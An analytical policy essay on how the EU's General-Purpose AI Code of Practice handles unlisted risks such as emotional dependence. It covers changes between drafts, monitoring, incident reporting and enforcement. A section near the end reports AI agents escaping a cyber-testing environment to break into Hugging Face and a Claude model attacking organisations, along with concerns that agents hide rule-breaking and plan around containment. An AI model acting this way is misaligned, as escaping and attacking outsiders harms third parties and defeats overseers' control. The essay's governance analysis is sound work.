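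The European Commission's third draft came closer to this proposal than the final Code does. Under the draft, signatories were not to restrict themselves to risks from "known model capabilities, propensities, affordances, and effects", and were to carry out open-ended red-teaming with experts or lay people from civil society and other affected groups. That duty applied only "when necessary", which would have let a reluctant company avoid it. The final text makes open-ended testing a standard part of evaluation but ties it to identified risks. It also weakens the role of outside groups, mentioning lay interviews and community consultation only as examples of how to gather information.

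Even extensive red-teaming might miss users' dependence on a model. A tester can discover in an afternoon that a model flatters people or discourages them from ending a conversation. It takes weeks or months to find out whether users neglect their friends as a result, and the answer may differ between a paid tester and a lonely person at home. A trial with volunteers, or interviews with people who already use a similar product, would probably reveal more.

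### How far the wording can stretch

A defender of the Code could say that this reading is too pessimistic, because findings from one part of the procedure inform other parts. If testers looking for manipulation notice that people have become attached to the model, the provider must consider that observation the next time it compiles its list of risks. It must also consider incidents involving a competitor's chatbot. The AI Office can publish a warning about emotional dependence, which every signatory must then take into account. Such warnings may be the Code's best protection against a provider that prefers not to look for risks.

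The Code's wording also supports a broad search. Under its glossary, "including" introduces a minimum rather than a complete list. A recital calls for "purposive interpretation", which means reading each measure in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. A provider would find it hard to justify ignoring sycophancy just because Appendix 1.3 does not name it.

These answers work well against a provider that relies on technicalities. They work less well against one with a plausible argument about weaker models, because under the same recital, readers should resolve doubts about Appendix 1 by going back to the Act's definition of systemic risk. Under that definition, dependence must be specific to high-impact capabilities, however broadly one reads the Code. The AI Office can make a provider consider the risk and explain its decision, but the Office may still lose the argument.

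### How the compulsory list changed

The compulsory list became shorter as the independent chairs revised the Code.

| Version | Risks every signatory had to address | Place of discrimination | Search for other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | On the main list | Room for further risks, such as those to public health |
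| Second draft, December 2024 | The same, with automated AI research moved under "loss of human oversight" | On the main list | Signatories "encouraged" to consider other risks |
| Third draft, March 2025 | The present four | An example among "other types of risks" | Required where a further systemic risk was reasonably foreseeable |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The present four | An example under the five broad types | Required for every model |

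The law firm DLA Piper lists the first draft's six risks in *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General Purpose AI*. Another law firm, A&O Shearman, explains in *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice* that signatories had to base their assessments on the draft's taxonomy. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), its survey on that draft, the AI Office asked participants what makes a risk systemic and which risks to add, and limited each answer to 500 characters.

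The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed its considerations for choosing compulsory risks. Major international frameworks should already recognise the risk, model providers should be able to assess it, and existing work should show that at least part of it can be assessed. These tests are sensible for a compulsory list, but an unanticipated risk would fail most of them. The draft still encouraged signatories to use them when looking for additional risks. The chairs removed these practical tests from the third draft, which made the search better suited to new harms.

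The drafts also changed what companies had to do after identifying a risk. The European Commission's second draft required tiers for every identified risk, with a target of 100% for those that had an unacceptable tier. After feedback that tiers did not suit every risk, the chairs required them only for the four selected risks.

A short list has advantages. Good tests for biological or cyber risk are expensive and need scarce experts, so a company that had to test for twenty risks might do all of them badly. Companies also know in advance what they cannot leave out, and the AI Office can compare them more easily if they all assess the same risks. This last advantage is limited, though, because the third draft also dropped a requirement to define tiers, where possible, on a "fixed and comparable scale". Two companies can therefore both assess cyber risk but measure it quite differently.

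The main objection is that the chairs demoted risks to fundamental rights. They did so for discrimination. The second draft required every signatory to assess large-scale illegal discrimination, such as that caused by widespread use of a model in high-stakes automated decisions. The third draft only mentioned "risk to non-discrimination" among the examples. But the objection does not hold for every right, since privacy infringements and child sexual abuse material were already outside the compulsory list in the second draft.

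In the European Commission's third draft, the chairs explained that they had narrowed the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the excluded risks serious but thought other parts of the AI Act, or laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation, dealt with them better. Their point about capabilities is fairly strong, since weak models can discriminate too.

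Relying on other laws has become harder to defend since then. The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems cover uses such as access to education, where discrimination does a lot of harm. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has delayed those rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. They also find that the Act does not adequately address the fairness of AI agents' decisions. Data protection law applies in the meantime, but it does not require the developer of a general-purpose model to test it for large-scale discrimination before release.

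The final Code restored part of what the third draft had removed. Signatories must now search under all five types of risk for every model, whether or not a further risk is reasonably foreseeable. The chairs added public mental health, economic security and the concentration of power to the third draft's examples. They also added serious infringement of fundamental rights to the capabilities that may be a source of risk. Discrimination and emotional dependence now have the same status. A provider has good reason to consider each, but can drop either by arguing that weaker models cause it too.

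A risk could still be added to the compulsory list later. The chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, in a statement on the final text published by the Future of Life Institute. Emotional dependence would be more likely to be added at such a review if providers had already studied it, but the Code requires this only of providers that identify it as a systemic risk.

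## Catching what the first search missed

Suppose a provider decides before release that emotional dependence on its chatbot is not a systemic risk, and within a few months some users cannot get through a day without the chatbot. The Code gives the provider several later chances to notice the problem and revise its decision, though some of them arise only after somebody has been hurt.

### Monitoring after release

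Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor a model from the day it goes on the market until they retire it. The text of the Code published by the Future of Life Institute lists eleven example methods, including collecting user feedback, setting up anonymous reporting channels, talking often with affected groups and watching social media for patterns of use. Companies can use all of these before any harm occurs. Several could reveal user dependence that a company wasn't looking for, since people who miss a retired chatbot often complain in public.

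But the Code requires both monitoring and open-ended testing only for systemic risks that a signatory has already identified. A provider that ruled out dependence has no duty to monitor for it. Still, every signatory must monitor for harmful manipulation, and staff who read user feedback for signs of it would probably come across dependence too.

Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The Code again ties this access to identified risks, but the measure doesn't stop evaluators from publishing other findings.

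### Incidents and near misses

Commitment 9 deals with serious incidents. A signatory must send the AI Office a first report within a set time of learning that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or for an infringement of EU law protecting fundamental rights.

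Signatories must report an incident even if they only reasonably suspect that their model was a cause. The first report covers the harm, the victims and the chain of events. A root cause analysis can follow in later reports, which are due at least every four weeks until the signatory has resolved the incident. Signatories must also look for incidents themselves, in sources such as police reports, news coverage and research papers.

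This duty applies whether or not the company had identified the risk, so it probably covers unanticipated harms better than any other part of the Code. It also depends more clearly than any other part on harm having occurred, and it suits sudden harms better than slow ones. If a user killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot, the company would have ten days to report the death once it suspected a connection. But there might never be an incident to report if a million users gradually stopped seeing their friends.

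A near miss can oblige a signatory to revise a Model Report even though no harm occurred. But signatories have no duty to report near misses separately, so the AI Office learns of them only as background to a serious incident or through a revised Model Report. A separate reporting duty would give the Office some evidence before anyone was hurt, as near-miss reports do in aviation. It would help less with unfamiliar harms, because staff can recognise a near miss only if they have some idea of what nearly happened.

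### Reopening the assessment

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. These grounds include serious incidents, but also developments that involve no harm, such as a new capability, a change in how people use the model, or a better testing method. An incident or near miss involving a competitor's similar model can also count.

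An update requires the signatory to repeat the full assessment, starting with the list of risks. The signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, so in principle it reconsiders dependence twice a year. But it may keep any part of its earlier assessment that is "still appropriate", and unless something has drawn attention to dependence, it will probably keep its old reasons for excluding the risk.

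The provider can also skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. That exception makes sense for biological weapons, where the danger comes mostly from what the model can do. But dependence can get worse while the model stays the same, because more people have used it for longer. A material change in use still requires an update, but the provider has to notice it.

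Outside experts can raise a risk without waiting for the provider. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a 60-member scientific panel in June. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, even if no harm has occurred yet, and the Office can then investigate. This ground for an alert doesn't mention high-impact capabilities, so the experts could raise dependence without first settling whether weaker models cause it too. The AI Office would still face that question if it tried to make the provider treat dependence as a systemic risk.

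Most of the panel's experts work in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, and they serve renewable two-year terms. On 9 October 2026 they held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models. They also discussed how well people can monitor models and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves. The panel can act before harm occurs, but it held this meeting after the incidents.

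The AI Office has launched a dedicated whistleblower channel for employees, which the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter had asked for in July 2025. It has also launched a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes all three as ways to report infringements. An employee who had argued unsuccessfully for keeping dependence on the list might not have an infringement to report.

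### Revising the Code

The chairs suggested reviewing the Code every two years, which would put the first review in July 2027. When enforcement began, the European Commission set out next steps that do not include a revision of the Code.

The chairs also wanted the AI Office to create a foresight unit, staffed by people with a strong record of technical work on frontier AI. They had watched the Office's staff move from one urgent deadline to the next and concluded that it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier and work out what it meant for the Office. Someone there now does at least part of that job. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office gave a presentation on new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research at a November meeting of the Act's Advisory Forum. Members also discussed AI companions as a possible subject for future advice, which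 could bring emotional dependence to the Office's attention well before a review of the Code.

### How hard companies look

Most of these routes rely on companies looking for new risks, but their published safety frameworks contain few promises to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve companies that had published frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Two researchers scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, and two others reviewed the scores. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

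One criterion covers the search for unknown risks, chiefly through open-ended red-teaming. It makes up 20% of the risk-identification score and is weighted 70% on the company's own work and 30% on third-party work. Another criterion, under risk treatment, covers monitoring for new risks after release.

| Company | Finding unknown risks | Monitoring for new risks after release |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10% | 5% |
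| G42 | 7% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 7% | 5% |
| Meta | 0% | 63% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 5% |
| xAI | 0% | 5% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% |

Even the scores above zero in the first column reflect very little. Amazon and G42 indicate that red-teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA writes that it may test for "emerging risks". OpenAI promised more in an early version of its framework, which included a dedicated workstream for adding new risk categories as they emerged. OpenAI also acknowledged in that version that its existing categories were almost certainly incomplete.

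Meta's score of 63% shows that a company can commit to looking for new risks after release and acting on what it finds. Meta is also the large company that refused to sign the Code. Cohere got half marks for looking for new risks but none for having a way to use the results.

These scores measure written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it promises. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper but got no credit for it because the practice was not in its framework. Some scores may also be out of date, since Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment closed. The assessors are also not fully independent. They work at SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, and they took their criteria from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the assessment.

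Still, nine of the twelve scores were zero, which is hard to explain away because a company could begin to satisfy the criterion with a paragraph. Model Reports would be better evidence of what companies actually do, but signatories send the full versions only to the AI Office.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cyber abilities escaped the test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

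The Code's list of compulsory risks already covered what happened, since it includes both cyber offence and loss of control. The setting was unexpected, because the attack came out of a test meant to find out how dangerous the agents were.

The Code's description of cyber offence may have made this setting easier to overlook. It describes models as "enabling" attacks, mainly by malicious people, so a tester would naturally ask how much help a model could give an attacker. The Code also requires testers to bring out everything a model can do and to compare its risks with and without safeguards. These requirements are sensible, since a test that underestimates a danger gives false comfort, but they also mean that a model may be at its most dangerous while the company is testing it.

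The later safeguards are a poor fit for such a case. Monitoring under Measure 3.5 begins only when a model goes on the market. The Code's security rules apply during development, but they mostly cover theft and leaks of the model, and much less the protection of outsiders from it. However, signatories may continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable, and the Code's list of risk sources includes the ability to evade human oversight. A company could have anticipated something like the breach by writing a scenario about a test going wrong, but a longer list of harms would not have helped much.

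The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN body, published a brief on the breach in September 2026. According to the panel, the default interpretation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. The panel was more concerned that today's training may produce agents that pursue their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they are doing. Bengio said researchers had long expected people to lose control of an AI system if its goal was misaligned, it was able to pursue that goal and nothing in its surroundings prevented it. He said all three conditions had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

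The remedy depends on which interpretation is right. If the problem was careless security, companies can fix it with stronger test environments. But if training produces agents that work against their instructions, a stronger environment may contain them only until they understand it well enough to plan around it. The breach is good evidence of weak containment, but the broader claim about training needs more than one incident to support it, and the UN panel draws on other research for that claim. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

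The UN panel also finds that the challenge for governance is moving from models to agents. This is awkward for the EU because the Code's safety chapter covers models, not the systems that companies build from them. Signatories do agree to consider the surrounding software as far as they can reasonably foresee it, and after the July 2026 breach they can hardly call an escape from a test environment unforeseeable. An incident involving a similar model can also be a ground for updating a Model Report, so every signatory with comparable agents arguably had a reason to reopen its assessment after the breach.

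### Do the rules cover a test?

OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly and told the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026) argue that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. Herbosch is a member of the EU's scientific panel.

The duty may well not cover every similar incident. The Code lists a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable within five days, but where the two texts conflict, the Act's definition of a serious incident prevails. That definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and infringements of fundamental rights law. It does not name cybersecurity breaches. If agents broke into a company and left without causing any of these outcomes, their developer could argue that it had nothing to report. The duty would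 then depend on what the agents did once inside, even though the containment failure would be the same.

A broader objection is that the Act exempts research, including testing before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers therefore say the Act does not cover such tests. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

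The lawyers have a strong case if the model has never been released. Their case is weaker if the agents ran on a model already on sale, because the provider must also assess that model's development for risks. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Agents that break into another company are acting in the real world, but the phrase seems to have been written for planned trials, and a court might not apply it to an escape. Signatories to the Code have separately agreed to assess risks during development, before release, though that commitment is voluntary.

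If the exemption covers these tests, the AI Office will hear about such incidents only when a company chooses to disclose them, as OpenAI did. That would be a serious gap for unanticipated risks in particular, because developers run their newest models internally before anyone else can use them, and a new kind of dangerous behaviour is likely to appear first during internal use.

### Enforcement since August 2026

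The breach took place just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Providers' duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The AI Office can now demand documents, access models to evaluate them and require a provider to reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

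The Office has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit alone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. A small team will tend to work on incidents already in the news, which leaves less time to ask why a provider dropped a risk that has not yet hurt anyone.

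The Office began with a general inquiry. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The answers on monitoring could show the Office whether anyone is looking for risks that are not on the list.

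The Commission later asked about the incidents. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Uuk, by November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That question concerns a source of risk and doesn't depend on any particular harm.

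Uuk also describes an open letter in which Pour Demain and other groups urged EU leaders to enforce the Act and the Code in full. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. This capacity matters more for unlisted risks than for listed ones. The AI Office can rerun a test for cyber offence, but to find out whether a provider searched properly for unlisted risks, it would have to do some of the searching itself.

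In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc writes that a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If the investigations go ahead, the Commission will have to decide whether a provider's duty to assess risks covers the provider's own tests.
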